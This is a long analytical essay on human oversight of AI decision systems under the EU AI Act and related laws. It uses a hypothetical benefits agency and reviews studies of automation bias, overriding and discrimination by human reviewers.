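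The most relevant duty here is in Article 26(5). If a deployer has reason to think that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. A caseworker who notices a pattern can alert the agency, but the agency has the duty to suspend use.

A company that breaches its duties as a provider or deployer can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms. Each member state decides whether to fine its public authorities, so our agency might face no fine.

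Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a decision can still be solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR, as the Court of Justice interpreted it in SCHUFA, even if the provider and the deployer have done everything the AI Act requires. The agency could have a well-designed screen and trained caseworkers who know about automation bias, and still suspend payments mainly because the score is high.

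### Does Article 14 overlook systems that work as designed?

One criticism of Article 14 is that it attributes harm to faulty machines and careless users, and overlooks the organisation that ordered the system. One way to test this criticism is the method Koulu used in her 2020 study of EU policy. The method, which comes from the political scientist Carol Bacchi, starts with a proposed solution and works backwards to the problem the solution presupposes.

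Koulu applied this method to three EU policy documents that preceded the Act and concluded that they treat humans and machines as opposites. She traces that opposition to a list that the psychologist Paul Fitts edited in 1951 for air navigation and traffic control. On Fitts's list, people were better at judgment and improvisation, and machines were better at speed and computation. If abilities divided this neatly, adding a person would supply whatever the machine lacked. Koulu argues that EU policy kept this assumption despite later research showing that people monitor automation poorly.

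Her findings concern those earlier documents and do not automatically apply to the Act, but her method does work on Article 14(4). A stop button is meant for a machine that has gone wrong and keeps running, while awareness of automation bias helps a user who trusts the machine too much. Looking for anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance only makes sense if the danger is a departure from normal. The preamble's reference to stopping a system "if it does not perform as intended" strengthens this impression.

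The table sets the five abilities against the three sources of harm, using the earlier examples.

| Ability under Article 14(4) | Malfunction: wages counted twice | Wrong use: fraud scores used to allocate flats | Violation by design: extra points for birth abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand and monitor the system | Direct help in spotting the error | Some help, if staff learn what the score can and cannot measure | Little help, since the extra points are normal performance |
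| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Makes the caseworker more likely to check a wrong flag | Makes staff less likely to defer to the score | Almost none, since a careful check may confirm the flag |
| (c) Interpret the output | Can expose the double counting | Can show that the score does not measure housing need | Can expose the extra points, if the screen shows them |
| (d) Disregard, override or reverse | Corrects the individual case | Lets an officer ignore the score | Can protect one claimant but leaves the selection rule in place |
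| (e) Intervene or stop | Prevents further errors until someone repairs the system | Halts the improper use | Halts the discrimination until someone restarts the system |

The first two rows fit the criticism well. A caseworker looking for anomalies would see nothing unusual in the points for birth abroad, because every foreign-born claimant receives them. A warning about automation bias would not help either, because the claimant may really have unreported income.

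The remaining rows fit it less well. If the screen listed the factors behind a score, the caseworker would see the points for birth abroad and could tell a superior. The power in (d) also doesn't depend on a malfunction. An overseer may decline to use the system "in any particular situation", which surely includes one where they suspect discrimination.

Paragraph 2 is stronger evidence that Parliament and the Council were concerned with more than faults and misuse. It names fundamental rights, and it covers risks from a system that people use for its intended purpose. Article 26(5) also requires a deployer to suspend a system whose proper use creates a risk. The preamble supports both readings, since it also calls for people to address a system's impacts over its lifecycle, whatever the cause.

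The choice of high-risk uses also supports the wider reading. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes what could happen if AI in critical infrastructure failed. For exam scoring and credit scoring, it refers instead to access to education and to loans, and a person can be denied a loan because of a credit score even when the scoring system works perfectly.

The Act does not rely on oversight alone to prevent such harms. It bans nine practices, including social scoring, and requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks and examine their data for bias before anyone uses the system. These earlier checks are meant to stop the points for birth abroad from ever reaching a caseworker. Under paragraph 2, oversight must also address the risks that survive those checks, such as a discriminatory specification that the provider failed to notice or thought lawful.

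So the charge is wrong about the aim of Article 14 but much closer to the truth about the means. To stop the discrimination in our agency, an overseer would need to know that birthplace raises the score and be able to compare claimants born abroad with similar claimants born in the country. Most of the second group's claims are among the 95,000 that nobody reviews. The overseer would also need the power to change the specification, which none of the five abilities includes.

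Overriding the flag is a poor substitute. The claimant did fail to report income, so a caseworker who overrode the flag would leave an overpayment running and might break benefits law. The next foreign-born claimant would still get the extra points. Pressing the stop button would halt the selection of every claim, right or wrong, and the director could restart the same software the next morning.

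Laux and Ruschemeier show that judging whether a result is discriminatory can be hard even for an overseer who has the numbers. In their example, taken from Langer and colleagues, a provider of hiring software treats a result as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system selects three women and four men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the provider's test, although selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. An overseer could reasonably decide that this is not discrimination. A system that passes the test may still discriminate, because EU law has no 80% rule and courts look closely at context. The overseer has to protect the applicants' legal rights, whatever threshold the provider chose.

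Article 14 leaves room for better means of oversight. It does not say that the people who carry out oversight must be caseworkers, so the agency could give the task to a team that examines results for whole groups. Because measures must match the system's risks, a regulator could also argue that software which may discriminate between groups needs a screen that compares them. This is the most promising use of the wider reading, but it relies on general wording in paragraphs 2 and 3, whereas a provider who supplies the five listed abilities can point to explicit text.

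### Why the Act asks only for awareness of automation bias

Automation bias is the only psychological bias mentioned in Article 14, and Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier EU provision that names a cognitive bias. Parliament had warned that people may come to trust AI more than their own judgment. It cited experiments and called for safety by design and appropriate training. The final preamble omits that explanation, and the binding text requires only that overseers can "remain aware" of the tendency.

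Being aware of a bias is different from resisting it. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act's weak wording may reflect the state of the science, since researchers are still unsure what causes automation bias in many uses of AI and what reduces it. A law that prescribed one remedy might soon prove wrong, but the cautious wording leaves it unclear what the duty requires. Laux and Ruschemeier fear that providers will treat it as a duty to notify, which they could meet with a paragraph in the manual.

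They argue for a stricter interpretation. Paragraph 1 requires effective oversight, so a provider should have to find out whether its warnings work and, if necessary, take measures to reduce over-reliance. This seems right as a reading of the whole article. A provider would reply that paragraph 4 requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate", and a court could accept that for a low-stakes system, but the argument would be weak for software that can stop someone's benefit.

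It is also odd that Article 14 places the duty on the provider. It does so because the Act borrows its structure from EU product safety law, which regulates whoever puts a product on the market. But the psychological research that Laux and Ruschemeier review links automation bias to tiredness, workload, training, task complexity and accountability as well as to screen design. The employer controls most of these factors, apart from the screen design, which the provider controls along with the instructions.

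If the supplier gives our agency an excellent screen with a clear warning, but the agency allows only thirty seconds per flag, its caseworkers will probably confirm many wrong flags, and blaming the supplier would make little sense. Laux and Ruschemeier would address this problem through Article 26(2), which requires overseers to have competence, training and support. They argue that because Article 14 also singles out automation bias as a danger, deployers should have to deal with the causes of it that they control. Article 26 does not mention automation bias, so this depends on a court or regulator reading the two articles together.

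Enforcing the duty would be difficult even then. A caseworker who confirms a wrong flag may have trusted the score too much, or may have misread a payslip. Proving bias usually requires evidence from many decisions, and re-running the agency's work as an experiment would be expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect cases to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine the training materials and check the time stamps for suspiciously fast decisions. The agency's logs are useful for this, but if it deletes them after the six-month minimum, a claimant who complains late may find the evidence gone.

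Article 14 could also lead people to rely on the output too little. It mentions only over-reliance, so a cautious provider could design a screen that encourages people to reject the output. Imagine that the agency's caseworkers overturned 2,000 of the 5,000 flags, including all 1,000 wrong ones. No claimant would wrongly lose money, but the agency would keep paying 1,000 people whose benefits it should have stopped. Laux and Ruschemeier think the focus on automation bias may reflect a choice to tolerate human error in order to preserve human autonomy. That choice is defensible for benefits, since someone whose payments are wrongly suspended can lose their home. In other settings, rejecting a correct output can harm the individual, as when a doctor wrongly ignores an alert about a patient.

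### The protection that the published proposal left out

The legal scholar Melanie Fink, in *Human Oversight under Article 14 of the EU AI Act* (2025), uses authority, comprehension and environment as markers of whether oversight can be effective. The Act is fairly detailed on comprehension, requiring that overseers be able to understand the system's limits and interpret its output. On authority, it requires the provider to build in the power to override and stop the system, and the deployer to choose overseers with the authority to do the job.

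The Act covers the working environment in much less detail, including the time available, the size of the queue and what happens to someone who disagrees with the system. A caseworker may have an override button and know how to use it, but avoid using it because every override requires a written explanation to a manager who wants the backlog cleared. Apart from the warning about automation bias, the Act addresses this mainly through the single word "support" in Article 26(2).

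*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) reports that a leaked early draft of the Act protected overseers from negative consequences. The Commission dropped this protection from the proposal it published in April 2021, and the final Act contains no equivalent for overseers who use their powers.

The Commission may have thought that a product safety law was the wrong place for an employment safeguard, so the omission does not prove that it considered such protection unnecessary. But without that protection, a caseworker who faces discipline for overriding too many flags has a harder case. The caseworker could reasonably argue that the agency has breached Article 26(2), because someone whose employer punishes them for using their authority does not really have it. Under the leaked version, the caseworker might not have needed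 that argument.

### How South Korea and the Council of Europe state the risk

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, applies special duties to "high-impact" AI. It defines this as AI that may significantly affect, or pose a danger to, human life, physical safety or fundamental rights in listed areas such as healthcare, hiring and loan screening. Operators must have people manage and supervise these systems. As in the EU, the definition depends on what a system can do to people, whether or not it malfunctions. The Korean law has no equivalent of the five abilities in Article 14(4) of the EU Act, so it does not direct overseers towards anomalies, but it also gives them fewer specific powers they can insist on.

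The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in 2024. Countries that ratify the convention must identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks by considering a system's actual and potential effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also have oversight requirements suited to the context. If a country considers certain uses incompatible with human rights, it must assess whether a moratorium or ban is needed.

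This approach suits the points for birth abroad better than a search for dysfunction does, because an official can start from the effect on foreign-born claimants without first finding a fault. It also allows that the right response may be to stop using a system altogether. But the convention places its duties on governments, so a caseworker in our agency could not use it to demand a better screen or more time per claim unless national law provided for them.

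## What reviewers catch and miss

Laws that require human oversight are based on the assumption that a competent person with the power to override a system will do so in the right cases. Researchers have tested this on radiologists, recruiters, bankers and law students, and a few public offices have recorded what their staff did. The results vary widely, partly because reviewers can fail in different ways.

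Caseworkers follow wrong advice when they confirm any of our agency's 1,000 wrong flags, and they reject right advice when they overturn any of the 4,000 right ones.

Selective overriding, in which reviewers correct the system according to their own prejudices, is harder to see. Suppose half of the 1,000 wrong flags concern claimants born abroad, and the caseworker overturns 500 of the 1,000. An even-handed caseworker would overturn about 250 in each group. A prejudiced one might overturn 400 for claimants born in the country and only 100 for those born abroad, leaving 100 claimants in the first group and 400 in the second wrongly without benefits. Both caseworkers correct the same number of errors, so a manager who looks only at the total would rate them equally.

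Warning caseworkers not to trust the software, which may lead them to overturn more flags of both kinds, would do nothing about prejudice.

### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

The best-known figures on following wrong advice come from breast screening. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard code that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed an AI system had suggested a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

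| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Dratsch expected wrong suggestions to sway the less experienced radiologists but was surprised by their effect on the most experienced group, which averaged more than 15 years of experience (RSNA, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*). If our caseworkers caught wrong flags as often as that group resisted wrong suggestions, 545 claimants a year would still wrongly lose their benefits, compared with 802 at the inexperienced radiologists' rate.

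These numbers can't be applied directly to an office, or even to a hospital. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they think comes from an AI, and involved no real product. The table also compares right suggestions with wrong ones, not with unaided reading, and some of the 12 images may have been harder than others.

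Studies often lack a baseline of people working alone. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee doctors, counts an answer as automation bias if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion, even if the trainee would have made the same mistake alone. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, sensibly lists people working alone as the first condition an experiment should compare.

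A smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include that comparison. Nine readers examined 20 cases twice, with and without AI. In the cases where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers gave the lowest rating for suspicion in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Nine people are too few to show that long experience makes a reviewer immune to automation bias, and the mammography results suggest that it does not, but both studies suggest that the least experienced reviewers are the most susceptible.

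### Copying a hiring system's bias

If a patient is assigned the wrong category, a second radiologist could find the mistake by reviewing that case. Bias in hiring is harder to find by reviewing single decisions because each one may look reasonable.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, gave 528 people in the United States, recruited online, four minutes to pick three of five candidates for a job. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified, and the fifth was plainly unsuitable. Names and club memberships indicated that two of the four were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. Each participant did this four times, first without advice and then with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or extremely biased. The researchers set the moderate bias at levels they had measured in three real language models.

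For well-paid jobs, participants had a 49% probability of choosing more white than non-white candidates, both without advice and with neutral advice. This rose to 75% when the advice moderately favoured white candidates and to 90% when it always did. It fell to 25% when the advice moderately favoured non-white candidates and to 9% when it always did. Under moderate bias, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the AI's rate of recommending white candidates, so human review corrected almost none of the bias.

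Scepticism helped little, as participants who rated the recommendations as poor still shifted their choices towards them, especially when the bias ran against the usual stereotype. Previous hiring experience made no measurable difference. People who first took a test of unconscious racial associations chose about 13% more candidates who did not fit the stereotype, but none of the direct comparisons behind that figure was statistically significant.

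Because the candidates were equally qualified, participants could follow the advice without passing over a better candidate, and nothing in the résumés gave them a reason to disagree with it. A recruiter with unequal candidates has more to go on. But close calls are common in hiring, and in those cases a biased system could decide who gets the interview without anyone making an identifiable mistake. Each participant also saw only a handful of recommendations, which made any pattern hard to notice.

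### Professionals who ignored good advice

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a study by the European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, found a very different result among professionals who had money at stake. The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to serve as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they received a loan and decided how much to repay. The researchers then recruited 1,411 human resources (HR) and banking professionals in the same countries. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, based on gender, age, nationality, education, income and an interview score. HR professionals earned more if the person they hired had done more sums, and bankers earned more if their borrower repaid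 more.

About a third of the professionals chose without help. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told both groups with a model which one it was, and warned the generic group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Even when a model graded one applicant two steps above the other, the professionals chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one.

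| Average result | Without a model | With the generic model | If they had always followed the generic model | With the fair model | If they had always followed the fair model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bankers: repayment on a loan of 100 | 109 | 110 | 120 | 107 | 115 |
| HR: sums done by the person hired | 59 | 60 | 65 | 60 | 61 |

The professionals without a model did no better than random choice, and those with one did not improve. This is a clear case of people rejecting correct advice, although the table probably overstates the harm, since the models were tested on the same 528 applicants used to train them. If our caseworkers confirmed 55% of flags whether they were right or wrong, an auditor who looked only at the 45% override rate would think they were exercising independent judgment, but they would be correctly overriding flags on 450 claimants and wrongly overriding flags on 1,800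 whose benefits the agency should have stopped.

The effects on discrimination are less clear. Without a model, the professionals favoured women, and with the fair model that preference disappeared. According to the team's conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, and the report's summary, the generic model turned the preference for women into a bias against them. But the report's detailed results show that the preference for women only weakened overall, and clearly reversed only among male professionals. It seems safe to conclude that the generic model moved choices towards men, but the size of the shift is uncertain.

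The generic model made professionals less likely to choose Italians, and the effect was larger among Italian professionals than German ones. The fair model did not change the German professionals' bias against Italians, even though its grades did not depend on nationality.

The people who mostly ignored the advice still absorbed its bias. Over thousands of choices, even a slight push in the same direction can change who gets hired.

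Before the experiment, the professionals had stated which types of applicant they preferred, and these preferences partly predicted whom they chose. The preferences had about the same influence with the fair model, the generic model and no model. This suggests that reviewers brought their prejudices to the job, and that the AI did not make those prejudices more influential. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair model to favour their preferred candidates, which is true in the sense that the preferences still affected their choices despite the model's advice.

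The professionals' reports of their own behaviour were also unreliable. Those who said they relied on a model were no more likely to have followed it than those who did not. Despite the warning, the professionals also rated the generic model as no less fair than the fair one. An agency that asks its caseworkers how much they trust the software will learn little about how they use it.

Interviews with 13 volunteers helped to explain the results. The volunteers tended to put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. One German banker told the researchers, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." The volunteers also thought they could judge an individual case better than AI, especially on softer qualities such as interview performance. They wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation and feedback on how their decisions turned out.

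Thirteen volunteers cannot represent two professions, but the banker's remark points to a problem that closer attention would not solve, because a reviewer who shares the banker's view will not treat profitable discrimination as an error. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), from the Commission's EU Policy Lab, concludes more broadly that organisations should stop relying on individual reviewers and instead monitor the results of the whole process.

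### When people and AI do better together

Adding a person can still help, despite the results of the experiments above. The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues covered experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Its best-known finding is that people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, but it also found that people with AI did better on average than people without it. The combination tended to gain when the people had been more accurate than the AI, and to lose when the AI had been more accurate.

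AI has improved so much since then that the average is a poor guide to any system an agency might buy today. The pattern behind it is more likely to last, and it is a problem for anyone who defends human review as a way to correct errors, because reviewers need better reasons to disagree with a system as it improves.

Many offices, however, currently rely on an overworked person and are not choosing between a reviewer and an excellent machine. In Los Angeles, court attorneys spend an average of four minutes checking each request for a default judgment (a ruling against someone who never responded to the lawsuit) against more than a dozen legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 debt cases in which the court had granted the judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the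 judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the creditor should have had to correct first.

The team then used large language models to build an assistant that checks each requirement and cites the relevant lines in the case file. In a controlled study with 66 law students, those who used it were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. The gains were largest for requirements that involved searching long documents, where students using the assistant made up to 62% fewer errors.

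These students could check a recommendation against its source in seconds, which no one in the hiring experiments could do. They also had more time than court staff. Worledge and colleagues consider the test conservative because unaided reviewers would presumably do worse under real time pressure. But an attorney with four minutes might also accept the recommendations without opening the citations, and the experiment cannot rule that out.

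Evidence on discrimination from real work is also encouraging. At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, an AI system has first offered them a list of candidates, which they can use or skip. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 of these jobs to test whether equally qualified men and women had the same chance of selection. Recruiters working alone produced fairer lists than the AI alone, and more deliberation was associated with fairer lists. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked through the AI's candidates and then searched for more themselves.

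Jobindex hides names, photographs and gender from its recruiters, while the Joint Research Centre showed gender and nationality for every applicant. That alone could explain much of the difference. Jobindex's recruiters could also add people the AI had missed, rather than only approve or reject its suggestions. But they chose when to use the recommendations, so the jobs in the two groups may have differed from the start. Nobody knows which of the contacted candidates got the job. Kaya also works for Jobindex, although the findings don't make its algorithm look good.

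A good system can still make people lazy. Kaya and Bogers describe an earlier study by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced colleagues when the AI was better. Dell'Acqua called this falling asleep at the wheel. Experience protected the radiologists to some extent, but it evidently does not help people who have stopped paying attention.

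### Overrides in real offices

Polish job centres provide the worst example. From 2014 they used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help each person could get. A clerk asked the questions, the software calculated the profile, and the clerk could change it. Jędrzej Niklas, writing for AlgorithmWatch in 2019, reported that clerks changed fewer than one profile in 100. Niklas attributed this to lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the process was objective. These reasons closely match several of Wagner's signs of quasi-automation. Niklas gives no error rate for the profiles, but the software would have to be remarkably good to justify so few changes, because a short questionnaire can hardly capture everything that keeps someone out of work.

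American judges follow automated recommendations far less often. Many courts use risk tools that estimate whether a defendant will miss a hearing or commit another crime. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, judges in one study followed such a tool's recommendation 70% of the time, and judges in other recent studies also often overrode the tools. The contrast is not surprising, because a judge has more independence than a job-centre clerk and hears from the people involved.

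Whether the overrides improve decisions depends on the judge. In one study that *Man and machine* covers, some judges outperformed the algorithm and others did worse. Additional information helped a model predict the better judges' decisions but not the weaker judges', which suggests that the better judges used it more consistently. The review also cites a link between race and longer sentences for Black defendants, and suggests that bias may explain some departures from the algorithm's advice. An average override rate of 30% could therefore include some judges who correct errors and others who add them.

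The most hopeful field evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since 2016, a model has given each report a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, a technical fault caused errors in the model's input data, so some of the scores screeners saw were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with the correct ones. Screeners were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval.

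Human discretion can reduce racial disparities as well as create them. In a later study of the same county, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues calculated that following the model alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which the county investigated Black and white children. The screeners' actual decisions narrowed the gap to 9%.

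### What the call screeners knew

The Allegheny screeners were in a much better position to disagree with the model, so their results may not be due to unusual diligence alone. They had taken the call and heard the allegation, which the model did not use, and they could look up the family's history in the county's records. If a caller described a serious injury and the score came back low, the screener already had a reason to doubt the score.

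The Joint Research Centre's professionals had nothing comparable. The researchers had restricted the models to facts the professionals could also see, so a banker who disagreed with the generic model was only weighing the same six facts differently. The participants in the résumé experiment had even less to work with, because the candidates were equally good. The radiologists could see the image, but they had no separate source to consult when the suggestion conflicted with their first impression.

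The screeners also made this kind of judgment every day, and overriding the score was a normal, if sometimes laborious, part of their job. Evidence from one county cannot show how much each advantage contributed. Separate information seems the most important, because authority and experience are of little use to a reviewer who has no grounds for disagreeing.

In the earlier example of wages counted twice, a caseworker who sees only the score and the income figure behind it will, like the bankers, probably either accept the figure or reject it on a hunch. The payslip provides the separate information that the bankers lacked. This gives some practical support to the law, which requires a reviewer to consider factors beyond the score.

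More information can also introduce more prejudice. A caseworker who phones claimants may be more easily persuaded by those who speak the language fluently. The Allegheny screeners narrowed a racial gap but did not close it, and screeners in a different office might have widened it.

### What laboratory tasks leave out

In most of these experiments, nobody could lose a home or a job, and the Joint Research Centre's professionals stood to gain or lose a few euros. The résumé screeners finished in about 25 minutes, while a real caseworker may review flags for years, get bored, learn where the software tends to go wrong and hear what happened to colleagues who overrode it too often. Experimenters can vary time pressure fairly easily, but it is hard for them to reproduce the pressure from a manager who wants the backlog cleared.

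These omissions could bias the results in either direction. Real responsibility might make reviewers more careful than online participants, or it might make them follow the score because they could blame it later. Long experience with one system might teach reviewers its weaknesses or make them less attentive.

The frequency of errors also matters. Dratsch and colleagues made 12 of 40 suggestions wrong, which gave the radiologists plenty of chances to become suspicious. Our agency's software is wrong in one flag out of five. If an improved version were wrong only once in a hundred, caseworkers might go for days without seeing an error, and there is little reason to expect them to be as alert when one appeared. Testing reviewers on such rare errors would take many more cases, which is one reason researchers seldom do it.

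Office records have the opposite weakness, because the right answer is often unknown. The Polish figures show how many results were changed but not how many were wrong. A bank never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. Allegheny was unusual because a technical fault allowed researchers to compare wrong scores with corrected ones.

Randomised studies in working organisations can fill part of this gap. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes one by Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in which an AI interviewed job applicants by voice and human recruiters decided whom to hire. The researchers tracked job offers, retention and productivity. They were studying the interviews, not how well recruiters corrected an AI's mistakes. But an agency could use the same approach by randomly assigning some flagged claims to a caseworker who does not see the score. It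 would then have to investigate a sample of claims from both groups thoroughly enough to find out which claimants were entitled to the money.

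## Choosing a definition of human oversight that a regulator can apply

The bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment took part in every decision and could reject any of the model's grades, yet they chose borrowers no better than chance. Their involvement would satisfy a law that requires only a person's presence, and probably one that requires the power to change the outcome, but not one that requires that human involvement reduce harm.

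### Presence, ability and results

An organisation meets a presence definition if a person takes part in the decision. A log of approvals is enough to prove this, so an inspector could check our benefits agency in an afternoon. The agency could fake oversight just as easily by employing somebody to click "approve". Baum and Laux read the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR as a presence test. The 2017 guidelines and later court rulings have made the test stricter.

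An ability definition requires that the person be able to notice a problem and act on it. California's test is roughly like this. The evidence includes what the caseworker's screen shows, how much time each claim gets, and what happened the last few times someone overrode a flag. An inspector would have to watch people work and interview them without their manager present, which might take a week. An agency can meet the definition on paper with training certificates, a job description that mentions authority, and an override button that staff are afraid to press.

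The certificates also go out of date. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people stay competent to oversee an AI system through practice, and that the AI now does the work they would have practised on. A caseworker who could assess a claim unaided when the agency bought the software may be unable to three years later. Xie and Cullen's *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) criticises laws for requiring effective oversight without defining it as a capacity that people can develop.

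A results definition requires human involvement to reduce harm. To prove that it does, the agency must compare outcomes with and without the caseworker, and know which claimants were entitled to their money. That means re-investigating claims. If each careful review takes an hour, 500 claims take 500 hours, and the agency would have to repeat the work whenever the software changed much. The agency can still cheat by choosing what to count. If it counts only the wrongful suspensions that claimants overturn on appeal, it can improve its figures by making the appeal form harder to find.

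A regulator can also learn little about a single claim from results. Review might halve the number of wrongful suspensions over a year and still do nothing for a claimant whose file the caseworker never opened. A court hearing that claimant's case needs to know what the caseworker did with the file. Unless the agency runs a trial before launch, results also come only after people have lost money.

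### Four conditions for an able reviewer

The most careful ability definition comes from Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They assume that the main aim of oversight is to reduce risk, and conclude that a person needs causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions to do that.

Causal power means being able to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Our caseworker has it over a single suspension, because no payment stops without their signature. If a supervisor routinely overrode the caseworker's refusals, refusing would be only what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. The caseworker has no causal power over the threshold for flagging a claim, or over the 95,000 claims that the software does not flag, so they can meet this condition for wrongful suspensions but not for discriminatory selection.

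Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what the risks are and which action would reduce them. A caseworker who sees only the score lacks it. One who also sees the payslips could catch wages counted twice, but would still miss the extra points for birth abroad if the screen did not list the factors behind the score. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14(4) of the AI Act covers understanding a system's output but does not mention its input, although a reviewer may need to understand both.

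Self-control means being able to choose any of the available actions and carry it through. People who are intoxicated or badly short of sleep don't meet this condition. Neither does someone whose job is so dull that a normal person couldn't help losing attention, such as monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles that rarely go wrong. A caseworker with a long queue of mostly correct flags might meet the condition in the morning but no longer meet it by late afternoon.

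A reviewer with fitting intentions wants to reduce the risks while giving proper weight to other people's interests. A racist who overrides a university admissions system whenever it ranks people of colour highly lacks fitting intentions, but may have plenty of power, knowledge and self-control. Conflicting duties are a more common problem. A caseworker whose appraisal depends on clearing the queue has a reason to confirm flags, and so does one who must file a report after every override. The AI Act has little equivalent to this condition because it regulates what people do, not what they intend. A regulator cannot inspect a caseworker's motives, but it can request the appraisal form to check for incentives to confirm flags.

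Sterz and colleagues hold that a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for reducing the risk. This is a useful test of whether an organisation is blaming the right person. An agency that keeps payslips off the caseworker's screen cannot fairly blame the caseworker for missing an error that only the payslips would reveal. Sterz and colleagues warn against treating this as a legal definition of responsibility, which varies between areas of law.

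The weakness of an ability definition is that it is vague. It requires a reviewer to have "sufficient" power and knowledge, and Sterz and colleagues defend the word because a factory robot and an admissions tool call for different things. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not say how much is enough. But on their view, a person knows enough if they know enough to achieve the aim of oversight, so the definition still depends partly on results. To find out whether payslips are enough, a regulator would have to check whether caseworkers who see them catch wrong flags.

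### Three levels and three layers

*Keeping an Eye on AI*, which grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers, defines oversight by both what overseers are able to do and what they achieve. Under this definition, an organisation deliberately assigns people to oversight and trains them. The work is often divided among several people or organisations. Overseers monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. They are effective to the extent that they make harm less likely and less severe.

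They can achieve this at three levels, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. The EDPS gives the example of a benefits system that passes a case to a person when income records conflict with what the claimant declared. It also warns against assuming that a system will do this if nobody has built a mechanism for it.

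Error detection means identifying bad outputs and deciding whether to override them. Synergy means that the person and the system together do better than either would alone, which also requires the reviewer to accept good outputs. Suppose our caseworker overturns 600 of the 1,000 wrong flags but also 700 of the 4,000 right ones. This counts as error detection, since 600 people keep their benefits, but not as synergy, because the agency now makes 1,100 mistakes (400 wrongful suspensions and 700 overpayments), compared with 1,000 if it had followed the software.

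Whether total harm has fallen depends on how bad each mistake is. If a wrongful suspension is three times as bad as an overpayment, total harm falls from 3,000 units to 1,900. If they are equally bad, the caseworker has increased it. A legislature that adopts a results definition must address this ratio, or the agency will choose one that suits it.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* also divides oversight into at least three layers and illustrates them with software that transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant from 0 to 100. Poor audio causes transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and these errors can lower the score.

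- In the real-time layer, a hiring manager gets a warning about the audio or the transcript and can ignore the score for that applicant.
- In the systemic layer, a technician watches for shifts in the scores of different groups and can stop the scoring.
- In the compliance layer, compliance officers judge whether a reported problem is really one of fairness. They can also stop the scoring and propose a remedy.

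In our agency, the caseworker would need an analyst and a lawyer. The analyst could see that the software flags claimants born abroad more often than other claimants with similar records, and the lawyer could tell the director that this is illegal. Baum and Laux also favour layers because a caseworker whose signature is a step in the process is partly overseeing their own work, and somebody outside the process can judge it more independently.

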